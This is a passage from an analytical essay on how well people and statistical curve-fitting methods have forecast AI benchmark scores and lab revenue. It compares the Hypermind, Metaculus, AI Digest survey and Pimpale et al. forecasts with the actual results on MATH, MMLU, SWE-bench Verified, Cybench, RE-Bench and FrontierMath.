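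Experts may also lose part of their advantage in discussion. Planned Obsolescence reports that both XPT groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A reader of the post found in the tournament's report that the experts' forecasts had started much higher than the superforecasters' and had fallen after the two groups debated.

Unfamiliarity with AI probably made the errors larger. It doesn't explain why people who knew the field well made errors in the same direction.

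### Base rates for new benchmarks

Forecasters often do well by looking at how similar cases turned out, and such cases existed in 2021. The best score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a system can predict the last word of a passage, rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year, an increase of 2.5 in log odds. The best score on MATH rose by 2.6 in log odds in 16 months.

LAMBADA was not unusual. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt assumed that progress slows after a first jump, based on a chart of past progress on a range of tests in a 2021 paper on the benchmark platform Dynabench. Another test went from 67% to 86% in a month or two and then took four months to pass 90%. A likely reason for the first jump is that the people who introduce a test run existing models on it without much tuning, and specialists then start working on it. For example, Hendrycks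 and colleagues ran GPT-3 with a 20-token limit.

A forecaster could have taken the possibility of an early jump seriously without predicting 50%. If she had started with the ordinary forecast for MATH, a bell curve around 12.7% with a standard deviation of 5 points, but given a one-in-four chance to an early jump that could land anywhere between 20% and 80%, her median would barely have changed. Her logarithmic score on the actual result would have been about −5.5, compared with about −31 for the bell curve alone.

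One problem with this explanation is selection. People brought up LAMBADA only after scores on MATH had jumped, and they remember tests that were solved quickly better than tests that nobody worked on. The Metaculus tournament included two records that did not change.

Steinhardt expected progress on MMLU to slow because he judged that the test was past its stage of early gains, but progress sped up. Using the history of earlier benchmarks would have made the 2022 forecasts for MATH much better and the 2023 forecasts for MMLU slightly worse.

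### Hard for people, hard for machines

Forecasters could compare models' scores on MATH with students' scores. A doctoral student in computer science got 40%, so it was natural to suppose that a model at 7% had a long way to go. Hendrycks and colleagues called even 40% impressive for a model, and Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he would be "super-impressed" by 80%.

Machines' past results should already have discouraged forecasters from judging how hard a problem is for a machine by how hard it is for people. The MATH paper cites a system that solved more than 95% of a set of symbolic integration problems, which most people can't do. Minerva's abilities were also uneven by human standards. Its largest version scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, eight points above the national average for 2021, but got only a little over 20% of 18-digit additions right.

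Human difficulty is some guide to which problems in a test are hard for a model. The best GPT-2 model solved about 15% of MATH's easiest problems and 4% of its hardest. But human difficulty doesn't indicate when models will improve.

This belief seems to have affected the XPT forecasts. Both groups gave the lowest probability to gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest of the four AI achievements for a person, and the highest to the result on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. The 2016 survey only partly fits this pattern, because researchers were too optimistic about robotics, where many tasks are easy for people, but also about games, where many are hard.

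Metaculus users also underpredicted object detection on COCO, and spotting the objects in a photograph is something that any child can do.

### Robustness as a control

All of these explanations concern forecasts that were too low, but the same people's forecasts for the CIFAR-10 robustness test, made on the same site with the same deadline and prize money, were too high. The table compares the gains the crowd expected by June 2022 with the actual gains, both in log odds. The MMLU gains are measured from the record in Lifland's notes, 49.8%.

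| Test | Expected gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| MMLU | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 0.2 | 0.03 |

The crowd expected moderate progress on every benchmark. Its largest expected gain was about three times its smallest, while the largest actual gain was about 80 times the smallest. Good forecasts vary less than results because forecasters can't know in advance which scores will jump. The smaller spread is therefore an error only when the forecast intervals are also narrow, as they were on MATH.

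A general tendency to anchor on the number on the screen would have improved the robustness forecast, because the record hardly changed, but the crowd forecast 4.5 points above it. Anchoring may still have affected the forecasts for the other tests, but it did not determine the direction of every error. The cap on width does not explain the direction of the errors either.

Neglect of base rates explains the errors on these two tests better than it explains the error on MMLU. By 2021, researchers had worked on the robustness test for several years, and specialists had already reported that gains were slowing, while MATH was only five months old. Forecasters who treated the two tests alike would forecast too high on robustness and too low on MATH, and both errors occurred.

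The control is also consistent with the explanations that forecasters had too little data or did not foresee new methods. Robust accuracy was in the middle of its range and had a long record, and no new method arrived that year, so neither explanation predicts an underestimate there. The control does count against the crudest remedy, raising every AI forecast by a fixed amount.

The idea that forecasters judged benchmarks by how hard they are for people also seems to fit the results. People can't see the changes that fool an image classifier, so a forecaster relying on human difficulty would expect the problem to be fixed soon. But recognizing actions in short videos is also easy for people, and there the crowd's forecast was 2.3 points too low. Another explanation fits equally well. MATH and MMLU test general language models, which were improving quickly with scale, and the other two benchmarks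 don't. Four benchmarks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### Hypermind's share of the error

The Metaculus forecasts from the summer of 2022 give a rough measure of how much of the underestimate was specific to Hypermind. Hypermind's median was 9.9 points lower than Metaculus's on MATH and 10.5 points lower on MMLU, or about half a unit of log odds in each case.

If Hypermind's forecasts were also half a unit too low in 2021, correcting them would raise the MMLU forecast for June 2022 from 57.1% to about 69%, slightly above the actual 67.5%. The MATH forecast would rise from 12.7% to only about 19%, 31 points below the actual score. This assumes that the gap between the platforms was the same in both years, which nobody measured. The gap may have been different in 2022, because both crowds had just seen the first forecasts fail and one may have learned more from it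 than the other.

Four possible causes are specific to Hypermind: the score display, the cap on width, any forecasts left over from 2021, and any knowledge its traders lacked compared with Metaculus users. Together they could account for all of the 2022 miss on MMLU and about three-quarters of the 2023 miss. They can't fully explain the low forecasts elsewhere, because Prieto's analysis, published by Open Philanthropy, found that Metaculus users also underestimated benchmark progress.

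The explanations that hold up are those that apply to MATH. Forecasters had too little data to show when scores would take off, no one had yet combined the methods that later raised them, and forecasters paid too little attention to how quickly scores on earlier tests had risen after release. Only the last of these was a mistake that forecasters could have corrected in 2021. Correcting it would have widened their forecasts but probably not moved the median anywhere near 50%. A belief that problems hard for people are also hard for machines may have added to the error, but the evidence is mostly a few remarks and the order of the XPT probabilities. Lack of expertise explains part of the gap between groups in 2022 but almost none of the shared error in 2021.

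## The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey and its successor

By late 2024, forecasters could consult three years of errors in earlier AI benchmark forecasts. On November 30, 2024, AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI, opened a survey asking people what AI systems would score on five tests by December 31, 2025. The survey closed on January 20, 2025, so lead times ran from 11 to 13 months. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), people were arguing at the time about whether AI progress was hitting a wall.

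Dean and Lifland came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland's Hypermind forecast had missed badly on MATH in 2022. He settled the survey's questions and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Most of the 421 respondents were early in their AI careers. According to Epoch AI, half thought that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. People with these views might tend to overpredict benchmark scores.

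### Five tests and their results

The five tests all bear on whether AI could take over parts of AI research:

- RE-Bench, from the research group METR, has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as fine-tuning a small language model. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system can score above 1.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.
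- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which teams look for weaknesses in programs.
- OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts.
- FrontierMath has several hundred original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days.

| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Error | Error in log odds |
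|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | −0.5 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | +1.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | +0.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | 0.0 |

The results exceeded the median forecast on four of the five tests, though only barely on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Across the four percentage tests, the average error was about +0.3 in log odds, compared with +1.9 for the Hypermind crowd's first MATH forecast. Two of the results are less certain than they look because the RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven tasks and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld figure from 66.3% after publishing its review.

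Forecasters who did well on these benchmarks still had to predict large gains. On OSWorld, computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks. The median forecast implied that AI would close about three-quarters of the gap to them in a year, but AI closed the whole gap. On RE-Bench, the median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours and the 90th percentile scored 1.22, so respondents predicted that AI would go from about the middle of a group of skilled engineers to near the top.

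Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer, and between 127 and 149 gave valid ones on each benchmark. About 81% of those intervals contained the result, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. On average, these respondents were therefore about as confident as they should have been, unlike the Hypermind crowd in 2021. But people who gave intervals may be more careful than the rest, and five results from a single year are too few to establish calibration.

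### Why Cybench came in high and SWE-bench Verified low

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found two main reasons the forecasts were low. Some people did not extrapolate the existing trend and said only that the test was hard. The fastest professional team had needed almost 25 hours for the hardest task. Many respondents also reasoned that companies would avoid reporting a high score because it would suggest a dangerous ability to carry out cyberattacks and bring scrutiny, so published scores would stay low whatever the models could do. Anthropic did report a high score, with Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of the 39 tasks it was tested on.

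A third cause was an outdated score in the survey itself. The survey gave the best existing score as 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Binksmith and colleagues say they did not know about this result while the survey was running. The median forecast implied a gain of 1.1 in log odds over 35%. The same gain from 45% gives about 71%, so the outdated score could account for 9 of the 20 points. This estimate assumes that respondents based their forecasts on gains over the current score, which not all of them did.

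Respondents who forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified gave good arguments that coding problems suit reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and that labs tune their systems for this test because they like to feature it in announcements. Some started from the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its new o3 model and forecast scores near 90%, arguing that scores tend to rise quickly to a ceiling once they reach the steep part of the S-curve.

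Epoch AI thought all of these arguments were broadly right and found it slightly puzzling that the score stopped at 80.9%. Faulty problems don't seem to explain this, because separate analyses put the error rate at only 5% to 10%. A better clue is that the many models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems at least once. For the median forecast of 88% to be right, one system with one attempt per problem would have had to do better than all of those models combined.

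o3's score of 71.7% was also a poor starting point. Binksmith and colleagues did not count it, because OpenAI had given o3 five attempts at each problem and kept the best, and a human programmer can't check her work against the hidden tests. Under the survey's rules, the record was 62% in December 2024 and only 70% by May. Respondents who relied on o3's score therefore started several months ahead of the record. Others started too low, from the 55% that the organizers first listed, which pulled the median down, but not by enough.

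Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecast for January 2026 was 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, and it missed in the same directions on both tests.

### The o3 announcement

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, about three weeks after the survey opened. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The later group generally expected faster progress.

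The change was largest on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24% within two months of the test's release. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. These must be percentage points, since o3's 24% had already beaten the earlier median. The final result was 40.7%, so the median was about 11% before the announcement and about 50% after it.

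The nearly perfect median of 40% thus came from pooling a group whose forecasts were much too low with one whose forecasts were somewhat too high. FrontierMath would have been the survey's worst miss if the survey had closed a day before the announcement. If it had opened a day after, forecasters would have overshot by more than they did on SWE-bench Verified.

The second group may have overshot because the 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, which tend to give lower scores. Epoch AI's best figure for o3 was 18.7%. The review's author had also overshot, writing in May 2025 that scores would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. One reason was that about three-quarters of the problems are at undergraduate or graduate level, so a model that could solve most of those might get close to 75%. In practice, the levels did not separate the problems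 models could solve from those they couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without a full solution.

Knowing about o3 was an advantage overall. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finished 16th of 413, and 14th among those who answered after o3's announcement, so only two of the top 16 had answered before it. If the timing had made no difference, about five of them would have done so.

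### Timelines and accuracy

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. The average score on the five benchmark questions was −0.014 for the early group and +0.059 for the late group, while leaderboard scores ranged from about −6 to 2. The difference has a p-value of 0.39, so chance could easily have produced it.

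The survey included few people who think advanced AI is many decades away, so this comparison tells us little about them. Even in the late group, most expected it by 2040. People who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. He and Lifland differ largely over how much rising scores show about progress toward machines that can do everything.

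The AI Futures Project wrote that the results would "naively indicate" that the world is on track for high-level machine intelligence in 2030, since respondents were about right on benchmarks and 2030 was their median date. But the group also found that respondents who expected it early and those who expected it late forecast benchmarks equally well, so accuracy on benchmarks can't support 2030 over a later date such as 2038.

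### Ajeya Cotra's scorecard

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third. She entered her predictions on December 13, a week before OpenAI announced o3, and was one of two early entrants in the top 16. Reviewing her results a year later in Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her answers on OpenAI's risk levels held up, and she expected somewhat more public concern about AI than there was.

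Her large error was on revenue. She predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be about $17 billion at the end of 2025, but it was about $30.5 billion. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, which for a fast-growing company is much more than the revenue of the past year. Cotra notes that she misread the question as asking for the year's total, which was about $17 billion. She doesn't think this explains the error, because she believes she multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, which would have been the right method either way.

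She called her errors the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be in practice. She suspected she had made the conventional mistake in earlier years but had no registered predictions to check.

### The miss on revenue

Other respondents made the same error as Cotra. Their median was $16 billion, and only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the result, the lowest share for any question for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) records nearly the same median, $15.7 billion, from seven people who answered a copy of the question.

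Confusion over the word "annualized" probably explains little of this. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to full-year revenue, and the rest were too vague to tell.

The outdated starting figure explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion miss on revenue. The organizers put the three companies' revenue at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion instead of $16 billion. The rest of the miss came from underestimating growth. Many respondents extrapolated from revenue doubling or tripling each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

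On Cybench, SWE-bench Verified, the later FrontierMath forecasts and revenue, the median forecast erred in the same direction as the starting figure that respondents relied on. Four cases are too few to prove that the starting figures caused the errors, and on Cybench and revenue the starting figures leave about half the miss unexplained. Still, this is an easier problem to fix than a bias about AI progress, since an organizer can keep the figures current while a survey is open.

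Accuracy on the remaining questions was mixed. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from low to medium for cybersecurity and a 65% chance that it would do so for model autonomy (acting without human control), and both happened. They gave a 30% chance to a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts that as having happened, although the organizers had expected to void the question after OpenAI changed its rating system. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with such weapons. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls, but about 0.6% did.

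### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026. Its questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", the speedup that people get from working with AI. The organizers do not appear to have published the median forecasts. In spring 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked for current values so that participants could check their predictions.

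The nearest substitute comes from Manifold, a play-money betting site that copied several of the survey's questions with the same resolution rules. The comparison is rough because trading continued after the survey closed, so the later odds draw on newer information, and because some of the markets had only a handful of traders.

One question concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single score and so is harder to saturate than any one test. The best score was 154 in December 2025. Epoch AI calculates that it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate that would take it to 168 by the end of 2026. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* expected a higher score, and their April odds implied a median of about 174.

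Another question is about how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. The time horizon is the length of task, in human expert hours, that an AI completes at a set success rate, here 50%. It was 4 hours 49 minutes at the start of the year. In early March, the median in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* was about 3.9 months, which would be roughly an eightfold increase in a year. One trader calculated 3.7 months from the record-setting models of the previous 12 months, so the median implied that the recent pace would roughly continue. By then Cotra already thought her own 2026 time-horizon forecast was too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

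The question closest to AI research uses OpenAI-Proof Q&A, OpenAI's test of whether a model can solve research and engineering bottlenecks. In May the 15 or so traders in Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* forecast a median score of about 39% but gave no 10-point range of scores more than a 20% chance. If OpenAI publishes no results in 2026, the question will resolve as ambiguous.

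For public opinion, the organizers replaced Gallup's question with a YouGov poll and use the share of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks minus the share who think the opposite. The last result before the survey was −11 points, and the odds in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* market imply a median of about −14. In a spring poll of 1,099 US citizens, YouGov (2026) found that 54% felt cautious about advances in AI and 47% felt concerned, but only a comparable poll from the second half of the year can resolve the question.

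Uplift may be the hardest to grade because measurements of it disagree widely. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found a coding speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The average in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 was 4 times.

All of these questions resolve on the situation at December 31, 2026, so none has a final result yet. This year's progress is easiest to see in revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI started the year at a combined $30.5 billion. By August, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had grown from $30 billion to $105 billion, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). That 3.5-fold growth in about eight months is slightly more than respondents to the first survey had expected for all of 2025. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies in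 December 2026 was $110 billion.

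## Statistical extrapolation against human judgment

In February 2025, a few weeks after AI Digest's survey closed, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three of the survey's five tests. They fitted curves to past scores instead of asking people. Their forecasts were for the start of 2026, so the same results can be used to check both their forecasts and the survey's.

### From a release date to a score

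The method has two steps. Pimpale and colleagues start from a model's release date, because developers of leading models no longer publish how much computing power they use in training. A straight line turns the date into an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between systems' answers:

z = cx + d

Here x is the release date, z is the rating, c is the number of rating points gained per year and d sets the starting level. An S-curve then turns the rating into a benchmark score between 0 and 1:

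y = σ(ez + f), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

The function σ converts log odds into a score, so ez + f is the log odds of the score and e is how much the log odds rise per rating point.

The team fitted the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model, because they wanted to forecast the record. They fitted the S-curve to all their models because they expected strong and weak models to follow the same relationship between rating and score.

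The following illustrative calculation uses the team's data for SWE-bench Verified, but draws the S-curve through two models instead of the whole set.

1. **Rating.** Seven models in the data had the highest rating yet when they came out, from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 (1,106) to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 (1,335). The best-fitting line through them rises by about 77 points a year and reaches about 1,400 in January 2026.
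2. **Slope of the S-curve.** Claude 3 Opus, rated 1,247, solved 14.8% of the problems, and o1 solved 34.2%. In log odds these scores are −1.75 and −0.65, a rise of 1.10 over 88 rating points, or about 0.0125 per point.
3. **Score.** A rating of 1,400 is 65 points above o1's, which adds 0.81 to the log odds. The result is −0.65 + 0.81 = 0.16, or a score of 54%.

The team's own fit also gave 54%. The match is partly luck, because two models can't fix a curve reliably.

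Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), an S-curve that depends only on time. The benefit of using two steps therefore comes from the data. Nearly every public frontier model has a chat rating, while many lack scores on a given benchmark, so the team could estimate the pace of general progress from more models.

The 54% forecast applies to models using a basic setup with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. Better prompting and software around a model, which researchers call elicitation, can greatly raise its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the basic setup and 62.2% with the best public one. To account for this, the team made a second forecast of 87% that included the best results from public leaderboards.

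### Backtesting

Researchers backtest a forecasting method by withholding some past data, predicting it from the rest and measuring the error. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the second, then used the two oldest groups to predict the third and the three oldest to predict the newest. The six benchmarks included the hardest MATH problems and MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU.

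The methods predicted scores from either a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. Some predicted the score directly, while others used the chat rating or PC-1 as an intermediate step. PC-1 is a weighted combination of a model's scores on several benchmarks that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. The table shows each method's root mean square error on frontier models, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points. This measure squares the errors before averaging them, which gives large misses more weight.

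| Input | Straight to the score | Through the chat rating | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computing | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method used release date to predict PC-1, then PC-1 to predict the score. For its forecasts, the team chose the second most accurate method, which used chat ratings and had an error of 0.095, because chat ratings are easier to get than PC-1, which requires many benchmark scores per model. Ratings also have no upper limit, whereas PC-1 stops rising once models max out the benchmarks in it. However, a rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool, which changes over time.

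A difference of 0.013 between the two methods means little when so few models set records. The chat rating was also part of the worst method in the table, so the backtest doesn't show that it is a reliable proxy for general ability. Some test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts for January 2026 were made 11 months ahead. The six benchmarks mostly require a single answer, while the forecasts were for agents that complete tasks in many steps.

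Some of the data also look wrong. The leaderboard used for the backtest gives Qwen2.5-72B, a large model, 1% on the hardest MATH problems, although its predecessor scored 38% and a model with 3 billion parameters scored 17%. Most likely, the grading software failed to parse Qwen2.5-72B's answers.

### The same three tests

The table compares the forecasts. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, it shows the team's forecast with strong elicitation. RE-Bench had only one forecast.

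| Test | Curve | Survey median | Result | Curve's error | Survey's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | −6.1 points | −7.1 points |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% | +16 points | +20 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.40 | +0.03 |

The curve was slightly closer on the first two tests, and the survey was much closer on RE-Bench.

The team missed on RE-Bench partly because it had little data. METR had shared scores for eight models, the best of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.51, whereas the survey gave its respondents a record of 0.60. METR had not put much effort into elicitation, and no better-tuned results were public. Starting from 0.60 and keeping the team's forecast gain in log odds would raise the forecast from 0.73 to about 0.83, so the lower starting point explains only about a quarter of the error.

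The larger cause was probably the arrival of reasoning models, which Pimpale and colleagues warned could make their forecasts too low. Only one of the eight models, o1, was a reasoning model. Its chat rating was 51 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it scored lower on RE-Bench, at 0.47. A curve fitted to those scores could not have shown that reasoning models would soon pull ahead, but survey respondents could consider that possibility. Epoch AI reports that those who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that reasoning models would do well on such tasks, which give quick feedback, and that developers would tune their systems for the tasks. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave few reasons, and one called the number "a naive guess".

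The 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better. If so, both forecasts were further below the true record than the table shows.

The team's forecasts for plain tools suggest that RE-Bench was not a special case. They were 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench, both about 27 points below the results. In log odds, these forecasts were too low by about 1.3 each, and the RE-Bench forecast was too low by about 1.0, measured against the team's assumed maximum score of 1.67. The comparison is slightly unfair to the team because the eventual records came from systems with better elicitation. Still, the curve did as well as the survey on two tests only after the team added the best public results. Without them, the same method would have done worse than the survey on all three.

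Changes in elicitation can also distort the past scores to which forecasters fit a curve. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software and raised the token limits it uses for SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the retested models scored significantly better. Anyone who had fitted a curve to scores from before and after the upgrade would have counted its effect as AI progress.

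Three tests are too few to show which approach is better. If each test were a coin flip, either the curve or the crowd would win all three a quarter of the time. To detect a forecaster who beats another on 60% of questions, a researcher would need about 190 independent questions, and these three were not independent, because the same few models set the records. More evidence would have to come from forecasts that have already resolved. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, that the field has too few of these to test calibration.

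### The dates the curves gave

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when each record would reach a high score. They estimated a range of dates by bootstrapping, which meant refitting the curves to 10,000 random samples of their data and noting when each fit reached the target. The range reflects how much the forecast depends on which models happen to be in the data, but it doesn't allow for a new kind of model or a curve of the wrong shape.

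| Target | Forecast date | 95% interval | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 – September 2027 | April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 – April 2029 | Probably by February 2026 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 – May 2033 | By the end of 2025 |

The forecast date for Cybench was about ten months late, and a model probably reached the target before the forecast interval began. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026, scored 100% on the 35 tasks that Anthropic runs. The full benchmark has 40 tasks, so if the model had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5%, just short of the target. The RE-Bench forecast was a year late, though its interval was wide enough to include almost any date. All three intervals extended further toward late dates than early ones, but two of the targets were reached early.

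The SWE-bench Verified forecast was only about a month off, but the score did not follow the curve. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported a gain of only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, over the six months to February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 93.9% in April, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. That increase, 1.3 in log odds, is more than the illustrative curve above gains in a year. The curve was too high in January, and it was right in the spring because of a jump it had not predicted. Anthropic released the model only as a restricted research preview, so it would not have had the public chat rating that the method requires.

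The jump surprised people too. In *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said he had never published his analysis of the test because scores seemed certain to level off well below 100%, and he hadn't been sure 93.9% was possible.

OpenAI's audit had suggested the same thing. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. These faulty problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, more than the earlier estimates of 5% to 10%. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Mythos Preview must have passed more than 60% of the faulty problems, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or because it had seen the original fixes in training.

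Memorized fixes probably don't explain the whole jump. *SWE-bench*, a reference page on the benchmark and its variants, also lists scores for SWE-bench Pro, a harder version designed to keep solutions from leaking. Opus 4.6 scored 53.4% on it and Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, a rise of 1.1 in log odds.

### Earlier curves and a case against them

Forecasters were drawing trend curves through benchmark scores well before 2025. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used OpenAI's published scores for eight sizes of GPT-3 on 11 kinds of task, such as translation and arithmetic. He rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and the best achievable result as 1, then plotted them against how well each model predicted the next word in a text, which improves steadily as models grow. Scores on most kinds of task rose along nearly straight lines, but scores on arithmetic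 and unscrambling words stayed flat at first and then rose quickly.

Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves, because noisy early scores don't show when an S-curve will start to level off. He thought the S-curves made the better middle estimate but were more likely to be too low than too high.

Finnveden first checked his trend in 2022, when Google published results for PaLM. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (Finnveden, 2022) reports that PaLM's average score was right on the trend he had fitted to GPT-3. He did not put much weight on this, because the choice of tasks to average was arbitrary and two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above the trend. Within three months, Google's work on Minerva had added more than 40 points to PaLM's MATH score without making the model larger, whereas a curve based on model size would have predicted no change.

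*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a blog post from May 2022, made the opposite case. It checked whether individual tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench that improved a lot from a small model to a medium one also improved a lot from the medium model to a large one. The correlation was about zero for several families of models. The author had expected a positive correlation because easy tasks would improve quickly at both steps.

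Readers raised three main objections:

- **Noise.** Many MMLU tasks have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The author replied that noise alone should make the correlation negative. If the medium model is lucky on a task, its first gain looks too big and the next one too small, and with pure noise the correlation would be −0.5. Another reader answered that a result of zero therefore means there was some real signal, about enough to cancel the noise.
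- **Scale.** Percentages squeeze differences near 0% and 100%. The author repeated the test in log odds and still got zero.
- **Too few models.** Each comparison used only three models, so it could show little about the shape of a curve, however many tasks it covered.

David Owen's backtest for Epoch AI supports the last objection, because it used 36 model sizes and its average error on overall scores was only 6 points. Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few had much larger errors, especially multiple-choice tasks. The curves still predicted single tasks better than chance or a simple average for each task. The 2022 post was therefore right that recent gains on one task are a poor guide to its next gain, but wrong to extend this to AI progress as a whole. An overall score averages many tasks that improve sharply at different times, which smooths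 the curve.

### Fitting the upper boundary

Contest questions are about the best score, while an ordinary fitted curve passes through the middle of the data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead fitted an S-curve to the upper edge of scores from thousands of publicly available models. The curve estimates the score that only 2% of models trained with a given amount of computing would exceed. The fitting formula penalizes a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve upward until about 98% of the scores lie beneath it.

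The researchers split the models from mid-2022 to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to one and checked it against the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The hardest MATH problems were the main exception, because newer models kept scoring above the old curve.

They also estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters, at the start and end of their data:

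| Benchmark | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Model size is the same in both columns, so the gains came from better training. Extrapolating from size or compute alone could not have predicted the rise from 3% to 94%.

The stability on the other four benchmarks is also a weaker result than it sounds. Most of the periods lasted three months, and the researchers checked new models only within the range of computing that the older ones covered. A forecaster predicting next year's record has to go beyond that range. Knowing the amount of computing helped only modestly. The S-curve's average calibration error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing.

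### Scores near zero

Extrapolating a curve is least useful when every model so far has failed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this, which is to give a model part of the worked solution to each problem and measure how its score rises with the size of the hint. In one version the hint is the beginning of the solution, and in another it is the whole solution with some words hidden.

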